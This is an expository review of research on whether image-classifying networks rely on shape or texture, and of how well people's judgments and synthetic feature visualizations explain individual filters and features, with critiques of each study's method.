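Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, put shape and texture in competition. They used style transfer, a method that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks each had to choose one of 16 categories. Counting only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was:

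| | Shape answers |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Training ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings raised the share of its decisions that followed shape rather than texture from 22% to 81%. The preference for shape or texture therefore depends on the training images, as does the reliance on backgrounds.

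The experiment sets the outline of a whole object against everything more local, including the object's parts. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, and some of their texture images show many bottles side by side. A filter for the neck of a bottle would respond to such an image and so contribute to a "texture" answer, although it is a part filter. Many people nonetheless took the result to mean that these networks respond to fur and skin and hardly at all to shapes.

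Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also found that many of the images are hard to recognise. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could give any of their usual answers, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. With the answers restricted to the benchmark's categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages imply that shape made up 16% of the combined shape and texture answers in the first case and 40% in the second, so the result depends heavily on which answers are permitted.

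A share also doesn't show how accurate a network is. Kim and colleagues point out that a network with 8% accuracy on shapes and 2% on textures gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They built a replacement test from 20 categories that people and networks recognise easily, 10 by shape and 10 by texture. Convolutional networks averaged 46% on the shapes and 63% on the textures. The two figures come from different objects, so they don't measure a preference either, but they show that the networks can use both shape and texture.

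### Taking one cue away at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information from a photograph and measured how much accuracy remained, rather than making shape and texture compete. They had three objections to the older test: the texture images contained pieces of shape, the texture also covered the background and so took up more of the picture than the object did, and people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines.

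Their test used 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 recognised with the most confidence. Each picture had an original version and four altered ones:

- **Global shape:** cut the picture into a grid of 3 × 3 pieces and shuffle them.
- **Local shape:** do the same with 6 × 6 pieces.
- **Texture:** smooth the surfaces with a bilateral filter, which leaves strong edges in place.
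- **Colour:** convert the picture to grey.

Twenty people saw one version of each picture for a fifth of a second and chose a category from a list of words, or a button marked "not clear". The networks received the same pictures, and an answer counted only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

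| | 9 pieces | 36 pieces | Texture smoothed | Grey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

(ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network. The last two rows are transformers, and the second of them learned from captioned images.)

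The standard ResNet-50 lost little accuracy when surfaces were smoothed, but most of its accuracy when images were cut into small pieces and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the older test may have made this look like a preference for texture. Shuffling small pieces reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The exceptions include corn, zebras and stone walls, which consist largely of texture.

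The same architecture kept 28% after standard training and 62% after a modern method that used more varied images and trained for longer, so convolution itself isn't the cause. The results also depend on the subject of the images. Networks trained on medical images lost the most when colour was removed, and networks trained on satellite images lost much more from smoothing than the others did.

The scoring rule affects how far the networks fall behind people. If a network's top answer counts regardless of its probability, ConvNeXtV2 keeps 75% with 36 pieces, almost the same as people, and the standard ResNet-50 keeps 36%. The stricter rule is somewhat justified because people could decline to answer.

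The claim in the title is harder to accept because the alterations weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measures, smoothing the images left about half of the texture, while cutting them into 36 pieces and shuffling these left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that depended equally on both would therefore lose more from the shuffling. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no method removes one cue completely without affecting the others. They did get similar patterns across their datasets with a blur that removes more texture, though it also removes more shape.

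Shuffling also adds seams between the pieces. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so when they are cut into 36 pieces, each piece is about 37 pixels wide. A BagNet's 33-pixel window fits inside such a piece in only 5 of 37 positions in each direction, or about 2% of all positions. With nine pieces, each about 75 pixels wide, it fits in about a third of positions. So even for a network that ignores arrangement, almost every window of the finely shuffled picture would contain a seam. The seams probably cause some of the drop from 83% to 28%.

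The network did fairly well when pieces 75 pixels wide, which can hold a dog's whole face or a whole wheel, were in the wrong places. It did badly when the pieces were half as wide and cut through the face. We would expect this if the network relied more on intact, medium-sized features than on whole outlines or fine texture. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) reports a compatible finding, that convolutional networks can learn fairly long-range arrangements, but only up to an intermediate level of detail, and that how far they do so depends heavily on the dataset.

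### The same pieces, two animals

Shuffled photographs can show whether a network manages without the right arrangement of pieces, but not whether it can use that arrangement, because the altered picture no longer has a sensible one. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, solved this problem with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. An image generator produces both pictures at once, adjusting the shared pieces until each arrangement looks right, so neither picture is a damaged version of the other.

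A network scores only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly. With nine categories, guessing succeeds once in 81 attempts, or 1.2% of the time. Some of the scores of the 86 networks were:

| Network | Pairs correct |
| --- | --- |
| BagNets (9, 17 and 33 pixels) | 2.8%, 1.4% and 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1% |
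| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on captions | 77.8% |

The BagNets serve as a check on whether the joins between neighbouring pieces give the answer away. If the joins did, a network limited to small squares could use them to find the answer, but the BagNets could hardly do so.

The two ViT-B/16 networks have about the same accuracy on ImageNet, yet one solves more than three times as many pairs as the other, so training evidently matters a great deal. Geirhos and colleagues had sharply raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers by training it on repainted photographs, but such training had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can prefer shape over texture because it has become worse at using texture, without getting better at using arrangement.

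ResNet-50 may have scored only 16.7% because the pictures are paintings in a simple style and it was trained on ImageNet photographs, so the score doesn't prove that it ignores arrangement. A network trained on captioned images from many sources has probably seen more paintings. Because both answers must be right, a network that named each picture correctly 41% of the time, independently, would also score about 17%.

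Doshi and colleagues therefore also compared activations inside the networks. In every layer of ResNet-50, including the last, two pictures made from the same pieces had more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained with captions, the two pictures of the same animal had the more similar activations, and by the last layer sharing pieces made no difference. Because this comparison doesn't depend on the network naming the animal correctly, it is the stronger evidence that ResNet-50 represents pieces more than their arrangement.

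Networks with higher anagram scores also tended to rely less on backgrounds. Across the networks, the anagram score had a correlation of 0.76 with a measure based on Xiao and colleagues' images, compared with 0.32 for the share of shape answers. In Burgert and colleagues' test, however, CLIP, a network trained on captions, coped with 36 shuffled pieces as well as people did, so a network that can use the arrangement of pieces may also be able to manage without it.

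### From a whole network to one filter

Most of these tests record a network's final answer, which combines the responses of many filters. A network that still classifies shuffled images correctly may therefore contain filters that depend on how the parts are arranged. Suppose the score for "dog" adds 2 points from a whole-dog filter to 10 points from several fur filters. Shuffling removes the 2 points, so the score falls from 12 to 10, and the answer may well still be "dog".

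AlexNet's fully connected layers have separate weights for each position in the last feature maps, so they can respond to a head at the upper left together with legs at the bottom, even if every filter responds only to a part. ResNet-50 can't do this at the end, because it averages each feature map over all positions before it computes the scores. If its scores differ between the two pictures of an anagram, some filter in its last layer must respond differently to them. This doesn't identify the filter, since one that responds to an eye beside an ear would be enough to cause the difference.

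Changing the background has a similar limit. If the network's answer changes, some filters responded to the change, but they may be object filters whose receptive fields include some of the surroundings. The network may also have detected the object even when its answer is wrong. Bersch and colleagues applied a transformer's final classifier to each image patch separately and found that in some misclassified pictures, many patches were still classified as the right object.

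Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many of a network's units encode shape and how many encode texture. They repainted photographs with various textures and formed two kinds of pairs: the same photograph with two textures, and two photographs with the same texture. A unit that encodes shape should respond similarly to both images in the first kind of pair, and a unit that encodes texture should do so in the second. Of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage, they estimated that 349 encode shape and 692 encode texture, and assigned the rest to neither. After training on repainted photographs, the estimates were 536 for shape and 477 for texture.

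These numbers come from adding up the correlations over all units and dividing 2,048 in proportion, without labelling any particular unit. The method assigned 276 units to shape in a BagNet that processes only 9 pixels at a time, so most of the 349 can't be evidence that units respond to whole outlines. Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, applied the same estimate throughout the training of a small ResNet and found that the shares rose and fell, so the split isn't a fixed property of an architecture.

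The direct approach is to show the network the altered images and record a single unit's activation. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, did this with an AlexNet whose weights were random. Of the 43,264 activations in its fifth convolutional layer, about 250 were reliably higher for faces than for other objects. Scrambling the faces, or replacing them with images that kept only the local texture, reduced the response to the level for other objects. This matches the prediction for a whole-object filter in the table.

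Random weights would be unlikely to produce filters for faces, and there is a simpler explanation. Baek and colleagues treated each position in a feature map as a separate unit, because positions that share a filter differed in what they preferred. A true face filter would respond to a face wherever it appeared. The test faces were matched in size and location, so a unit that responded to a dark patch above a light one at a particular place could be counted as face-selective. Scrambling the faces would move the patches, and the unit would stop responding.

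Janini and Cichy (2026) tested this kind of unit more strictly in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*. They selected units that preferred faces in one set of images, then tested them on two other sets, one in colour on white backgrounds and one in black and white on scrambled backgrounds. In an untrained ResNet-50, the preference didn't carry over. Baek and colleagues found that their units' preference did carry over to new faces, but they used a different network and different images, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

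In eight ResNet-50s trained without labels, the preference for faces did not carry over between image sets in the earlier layers, but it did in the last layer, where 3.6% of the units preferred faces in all three sets. Those units also responded more to round textures, such as bubbles, than to angular ones, such as metal gratings. Neither texture contains a face, so even units that prefer faces across image sets can also prefer simple curves.

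## How well people predict a filter from its pictures

Someone who has studied the pictures of a filter should be able to predict which of two new photographs will excite it more. Researchers can test this without first naming the filter. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* argues that measuring what people can do with the pictures is more practical than asking whether a filter's response fits a definition, because many everyday categories have no exact definition.

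### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues designed the test that Colin and colleagues adapted in 2024 to compare neurons with directions. Participants saw nine images from the top of a GoogLeNet filter's activation range and nine from the bottom, then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the top nine. One photograph came from near the top of the filter's ranking of 50,000 photographs and the other from near the bottom. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

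The reference images were either photographs or synthetic pictures made by the method of *Feature Visualization*. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 filters. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures, 92% with photographs, and close to half the time with no reference images. The synthetic pictures clearly helped, but the photographs helped more, which surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included them only as a baseline. With photographs, people were also more often certain of their correct answers and gave them about 3.7 seconds sooner.

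A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 filters, varied the number of reference images:

| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine from each extreme | 91% | 72% |
| One exciting image only | 73% | 64% |

Papers often print a single synthetic picture per filter, but here such a picture raised accuracy only 14 points above guessing. The 13 participants without a background in the field did about as well as the 10 with one, with no significant difference between the groups. Filters chosen for their clear pictures were only slightly easier to predict than random ones. This is mildly reassuring about published examples, although the result comes from nine chosen filters and ten people.

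People's higher scores with photographs don't prove that the photographs gave them a better idea of what the filters respond to. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a filter for feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, with beaks, claws and sky. The test photograph that excites the filter would probably show a bird too, so a participant who thought the filter responded to birds would answer correctly. A synthetic picture of only feathers might describe the filter more accurately but be harder to match to a photograph of a bird on a branch.

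For the same reason, the test can hardly distinguish a part from an object. A participant who thinks a filter responds to dogs and one who thinks it responds to dogs' heads will give the same answer if one photograph shows a dog's face and the other a plate of food. Their answers would differ only for a pair such as a close-up of a dog's head and a dog seen from behind, and choosing photographs from the two extremes seldom produces such a pair.

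In the study by Borowski and colleagues, the filters people found easiest seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes. Very small parts, such as eyes, were among the features that made filters difficult. For one filter in mixed4a, eyes appeared in the synthetic pictures at both extremes, yet eight of ten people chose correctly with those pictures and nine of ten with photographs. The researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly and didn't know how they had done it.

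### Covering part of the photograph

Matching the subject no longer helps when both choices are copies of the same photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly excited a GoogLeNet filter and made two copies of each, covering part of each copy with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it left the activation highest in one copy and lowest in the other. Participants saw both copies and had to say which excited the filter more.

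The researchers assigned 50 online workers to each kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Nine synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

People can reach 60% without any pictures because some ways of guessing are better than others. Always choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object gave 63%, as did always choosing the one in which it covered the plainer region. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By that definition, the synthetic pictures added about 7 percentage points here, compared with roughly 30 in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment.

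Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so carelessness can't explain the low scores. Some trials were hard, and people tended to do worse when the two squares had similar effects on the activation. For most filters, people scored close to chance or just above it, but a few filters were much easier, including one that apparently responded to a combination of yellow and black.

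Photographs had beaten synthetic pictures by 9 to 19 points when people chose between two different photographs, but here they had no lead. This is consistent with much of the earlier lead having come from matching the subject, but doesn't prove it, because all the scores were so low that a real difference between the kinds of picture may not have shown up.

Zimmermann and colleagues introduce their study by asking whether a filter responds to an eye or to a dog's whole face. Their test can rarely distinguish the two, because a 90-pixel square covers about a sixth of a picture 224 pixels wide. A square that hides the eye usually hides much of the face too, so people with either belief would choose the same copy. The test works better for parts that are far apart, such as a dog's paws and head, because people who disagree about which one the filter responds to will choose different copies.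 The researchers acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit the test's precision. Smaller squares would at least make it possible to compare the eye with the face.

### Nine networks of different sizes

There were two reasons to hope that networks developed after GoogLeNet (2014) would be easier to understand. A larger network has more filters, so each filter might not need to have several meanings. Networks trained on more data also make decisions that agree more closely with people's. In a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested both ideas using the task of choosing between two photographs.

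The study compared nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. The study analyzed 76,000 answers about 767 units, which were channels in the convolutional networks.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Most of the differences between networks were too small to be significant, and the most modern designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, scored lower than GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, didn't predict how well people did. People also did better with photographs than with synthetic pictures for every network that had both. The researchers made no synthetic pictures for the transformers because no existing method seemed sound enough.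 Adversarial training of a ResNet-50 made its synthetic pictures more helpful, but still much less helpful than photographs.

They then made the test harder for two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captions. They kept the same reference images but made the two photographs to choose between less extreme, with the one that excited the unit now at the 99th percentile of its activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthetic pictures. It dropped further with photographs at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that people had found easiest did not necessarily stay easy.

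Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is quite limited. They consider the harder test fair because the activations decline smoothly instead of forming a separate peak at the top. But the photograph at the 99th percentile of 1.3 million ranks about 13,000th, and an ImageNet category has only about 1,300 photographs. If a filter responds most strongly to a single category, the photograph at that rank may not show anything from it, and a participant who correctly understood the strongest responses would have no basis for an answer. The drop in accuracy shows that pictures of the extremes are a poor guide to moderate activations, but it may be partly because the filter itself responds to different things at different levels of activation.

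The method is also expensive; the researchers estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. According to the companion web page, Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score reproduces the human ranking of the networks. If that ranking is distorted, the score may well be distorted in the same way.

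### Right answers by elimination

Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they had looked for the photograph that matched the unexciting images and then chosen the other one. Colin and colleagues' 2026 study shows a trial in which this is easy. The unexciting images make it obvious that the unit isn't a corn detector, so a participant can rule out the photograph of corn without knowing what the unit does respond to.

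When the researchers replaced only the exciting images with uninformative ones from the middle of the ranking, people still did better than chance on ResNet-50, and they did so on a second network too:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct with the real exciting images (2023 study) | 83% | 80% |
| Correct with uninformative ones | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in points | 23 | 26 |

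The control scores come from 62 people for ResNet-50 and 46 for the transformer, and both are significantly above 50%. Measured from these baselines instead of from 50%, the transformer is ahead, although ResNet-50 had the higher raw score. (Colin and colleagues give its lead over the baseline as 27 points, presumably from unrounded figures.)

However, the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Subtracting it ignores that a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. For ResNet-50, the real images raised the score by 23 of the 40 points between the baseline and a perfect score, or 57.5%. For the transformer, they raised it by 26.4 of 46.4 points, or 56.9%. By that measure the two networks are practically equal. The control is therefore a good reason not to rank networks by their raw scores, but only a weak reason to prefer the opposite ranking.

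Elimination also poses a problem for understanding the filter. Borowski and colleagues read the activations before the rectifier, so their unexciting images were those with the most negative activations. GoogLeNet's rectifier then turns every negative value into zero. A participant who has learned what drives the filter strongly negative can use that to choose correctly, but the filter passes the same zero to later layers for such an image as for one that left it at zero.

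### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Each participant saw a synthetic picture of a feature, made with MACO, along with nine photographs that strongly activated the feature and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

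The features in these tasks came from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six vision transformers, not from convolutional filters, so the scores below can't be read as scores for filters. The features also depend on the autoencoder's random start. A second autoencoder trained from a different start recovered only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Excluding the unrecovered features changed the median click scores by at most about 3 points.

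To score a click, the researchers compared it with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels in the heatmap that are cooler than the clicked one, and m the share that are cooler than the heatmap's average. The score is

```
0.5 × p / m                          if p is less than m
0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)        otherwise
```

Suppose a feature is active in one small area, so that 80% of the pixels have below-average activation (m = 0.8). A click on a pixel more active than 90% of the others (p = 0.9) scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.75. If the activation is more spread out and m is 0.5, the same p gives a score of 0.9.

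Clicking on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. Random clicks would actually average 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.5 in the spread-out case and 0.35 in the concentrated one. People might also beat chance by always clicking on the main object, because the researchers selected features for their importance to a classifier's answer, and many of these probably lay on that object. They report no score for people who clicked without seeing the pictures of the feature, so it isn't clear how much the pictures helped.

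They scored descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is how closely CLIP, the model trained on captioned images, matches the words to crops of the nine photographs around the point of highest activation. Unrelated descriptions average 0.19, and the scores ran from 0.13 to 0.35. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The table gives click scores out of 100:

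| Transformer | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S/16, a smaller one, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The four general-purpose models at the bottom scored lower on all three measures than the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, which is about the same size. The order of the click scores depends somewhat on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B/16 still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The smaller ViT-S/16 fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP.

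They also conclude that how well a model performs visual tasks is unrelated to how well people understand its features, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlation between plausibility and accuracy at outlining objects was −0.77, which is large but not statistically significant with so few models.

The click task can distinguish a part from an object better than the choice between two photographs can. If a feature responds to wheels, a participant who thinks it responds to cars may click on a door and get a low score. The reverse mistake is harder to catch, because the heatmap for a feature that responds to the whole car also covers the wheels, so a participant who thinks it responds to wheels can still score well.

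Descriptions can name a part directly, but scoring them against cropped images may favour those that do. Colin and colleagues illustrate the effect of cropping with a feature for which they considered "stingray's bulging eyes" a better description than "stingray". Both descriptions scored 0.312 against full photographs, but against the crops the one that mentions the eyes scored 0.290 and "stingray" scored 0.261. The crops are 96 pixels wide, so they often show only part of an animal even if the feature responds to all of it. "Stingray" would therefore probably score lower on the crops even if it were the right description.

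### Concentrated activations

The best predictor of a model's scores was how concentrated its features' activations were. Colin and colleagues measured concentration on a scale from 0, for a heatmap with the same value everywhere, to 1, for a heatmap with all its heat on a single pixel. Across the six models, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 with the click scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Their explanation is that a concentrated activation points to something definite, such as an object part or a texture, while a diffuse one leaves people to guess what the active regions have in common.

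The formula for scoring clicks probably didn't produce this result, because it gives lower scores to random and near-miss clicks when the activation is concentrated. But the correlations are based on six averages, and the models differ in many other ways. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar link among individual units and found no reliable one. The two findings are compatible because clicks are scored by location, whereas people in the 2023 study only chose between two photographs. Some aspect of training could also make a model's activations more concentrated and, separately, make its features easier to describe.

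The measure ignores whether the hot pixels are next to each other, so two hot spots on a bicycle's wheels count the same as one spot of their combined size on the frame. A concentrated activation is therefore not necessarily a response to a part. The researchers also used a rougher measure of whether the hot pixels form groups, which correlated significantly only with agreement. If concentration does help people, though, they should find background features harder to understand than features for wheels or eyes, because background features often spread across a lawn or a sky.

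### Confidence and accuracy

In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, people were more confident with photographs and were also right more often, so confidence was a fair guide to which kind of picture worked better. It was a much poorer guide to which transformer's features people understood. For DINOv2, confidence was high but scores were low. Overall, confidence had a correlation of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement.

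Participants had different tasks in the two studies. Choosing between two photographs only requires them to see a resemblance, and a strong resemblance makes them both confident and correct. To describe a feature, they have to work out which of several shared properties matters. If nine photographs all show a bird on a branch, participants easily think of "bird", and nothing in the photographs shows them that the feature responds to feathers. An annotator's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a filter's name is right, particularly when the question is whether the filter responds to a part or to the whole object.

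People who see the same pictures don't always reach the same conclusion either. In the test with covered squares, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how often pairs of participants chose the same copy, corrected for chance. Agreement was at most 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and people who had seen synthetic pictures agreed relatively little with one another.

### Ratings that go beyond the top images

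All these tests show people images from the extremes of a unit's range, and so do most studies in which people rate written descriptions. Raters usually say whether a description fits a filter's top images, which doesn't show whether it fits images that excite the filter less, or whether everything it describes excites the filter. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave online workers a description and 15 photographs from across the range of activations, and asked them to tick the photographs that contained what it described. The score is the correlation between the ticks and the unit's activations, so a description scores lower if it fits many photographs that leave the unit inactive.

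Having three people check all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 for one description, but a small random sample would probably contain no examples of a rare concept. The researchers therefore sampled some photographs more often than others, favouring those where both the activation and SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept was present were far from average. They corrected for the uneven sampling by giving less weight to photographs that were more likely to be picked, so one that was ten times as likely to be picked as in a random sample counted a tenth as much. This gave the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the photographs.

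The workers' errors were a bigger obstacle than one might think. In a trial with clear concepts, such as lizards, their answers were wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 photographs show a lizard, one worker checking them all at that error rate would tick about 44 lizards and 6,500 other things. Oikarinen and colleagues dealt with this by combining the ticks with a prior, an estimate of how likely the concept was to be present before anyone looked. With a prior of 1% and two workers who both tick a photograph, the probability that the concept is really there is

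```
0.01 × 0.87² / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) = 0.31
```

They also tried using SigLIP's estimate for each photograph as the prior. If that estimate is 50%, two ticks raise the probability to 98%. This made the scores more accurate in their trials, but the scores then depend partly on a machine's estimates.

In the main study, workers checked descriptions from five automatic methods for 100 neurons in the last stage of a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. Each ResNet-50 neuron was the average of one feature map. The best method, Linear Explanations, can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it was limited to one concept. With the 1% prior, its descriptions had an average correlation of 0.18 with the ResNet-50 neurons' activations and 0.15 with the transformer's. The other four methods scored between 0.12 and 0.16 on ResNet-50, so the lead of Linear Explanations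 there was not much larger than the margin of error.

A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Remaining errors in the ticks probably lower the figure, and a yes-or-no concept can't follow an activation that varies by degrees. Even so, the correlation is far lower than one would expect from Network Dissection's names, which had approval rates of 70% or more when people judged them on top images. Oikarinen and colleagues think that Linear Explanations did best because it is the only method that fits its descriptions to the whole range of activations. Descriptions from the two methods that use large language models were sometimes very accurate for the strongest activations but too specific for the rest.

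This is the only test that requires a description to fit a unit's moderate and weak responses as well as its strongest, but it is poorly suited to distinguishing a part from an object. Workers tick a photograph if the thing described appears anywhere in it. Most photographs of cars would therefore get a tick for both "wheel" and "car", and the two descriptions would have similar correlations with a wheel filter's responses. Separating them requires photographs of wheels without cars and of cars whose wheels are hidden, which the sampling method does not deliberately include.

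## Whether a synthetic picture reflects how photographs are processed

When people had to choose between two different photographs, real reference images helped them more than synthetic ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Don't trust your eyes* that this may be because a synthetic picture can excite its target through activations in earlier layers that are quite different from those a photograph produces. They devised a check for this. All airplanes have wings, so photographs of airplanes should excite some of the same units as the network processes them, and a good synthetic picture of an airplane should excite those units too. If it doesn't, it can't explain how the network recognises airplanes in photographs, even if it looks like an airplane.

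### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten pictures of each class output in GoogLeNet, using the method of *Feature Visualization*. They ran these pictures and ImageNet's validation photographs through the network, left out the photographs it misclassified, and compared the activations in 138 layers and sub-layers.

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks a layer's activations from highest to lowest for each image and measures how well two rankings agree. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones 0 and opposite ones −1. Here is an invented layer with four activations:

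| Image | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Correlation with photograph A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph A | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Photograph B | 30 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Synthetic picture | 20 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

Only the order counts, so it makes no difference that the synthetic picture's activations are mostly larger.

A correlation means little without something to compare it with, so they put it on a scale between two baselines:

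```
score = (S − D) / (P − D)
```

P is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, D is the average between photographs of different classes, and S is the average between a class's photographs and its synthetic pictures. If P is 0.50, D is 0.30 and S is 0.32, the score is 0.1. A score of 0 means that a synthetic picture of a cat resembles photographs of cats no more than photographs of pizzas do.

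The score stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues would accept differences between synthetic pictures and photographs in low-level detail such as edges, but they expect agreement in the middle and upper layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units that respond to parts of objects.

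The rise in agreement in the last layers is only weak evidence that the network processes synthetic pictures the way it processes photographs. The optimisation changes each picture until its class score is high, and the last layers feed directly into that score, so some agreement in those layers is almost guaranteed.

### How much the low scores prove

The comparison treats every position in a feature map separately. GoogLeNet's largest layer has 802,816 activations, one for each of 64 filters at 112 × 112 positions. A cat on the left of one photograph and a cat on the right of another therefore excite different activations, even if they excite the same filters. As a result, P and D differ little in the early layers, and the researchers dropped the few layers where the difference was below 0.01. A picture filled with repeated eyes may also score lower because of its layout. Averaging each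 feature map over all positions before the comparison would show whether the same filters respond, regardless of position.

Another possibility is that synthetic pictures score badly just because they are unusual images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by recomputing the baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which contains only things outside those classes. In both collections, two photographs of the same kind of thing still resembled each other much more than synthetic pictures resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. They conclude that a simple change of dataset can't explain the low scores, although the step from photographs to synthetic pictures may be a much larger change.

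The check compares an unusual image with ordinary ones, but this control compares unusual photographs with each other. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer control. If the drawings also scored near 0, the result would be less specific to synthetic pictures.

The check also counts resemblance in the background. Photographs of airplanes usually include sky, so the activations they share include those for sky. A synthetic airplane on plain grey would score lower for lacking them, even though Olah and colleagues wanted synthesis to separate an object from its usual surroundings. The missing sky can't fully explain a score near 0, since a good picture should still score something for the wings.

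Failing the check counts against a synthetic picture, but passing it doesn't show what the unit responds to. The second point matters more for telling objects from backgrounds, and Geirhos and colleagues make it themselves. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds to the grass but not to the cows. A realistic synthetic picture of cows on grass would pass the check, but a viewer couldn't tell from it that the cows were irrelevant.

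### From class outputs to filters

The researchers tested class outputs because the training labels fix what each one should respond to. A filter in a middle layer has no such label. One could replace the class's photographs with those that activate the filter most and compare activations in the layers below it, but the experiment didn't include this test.

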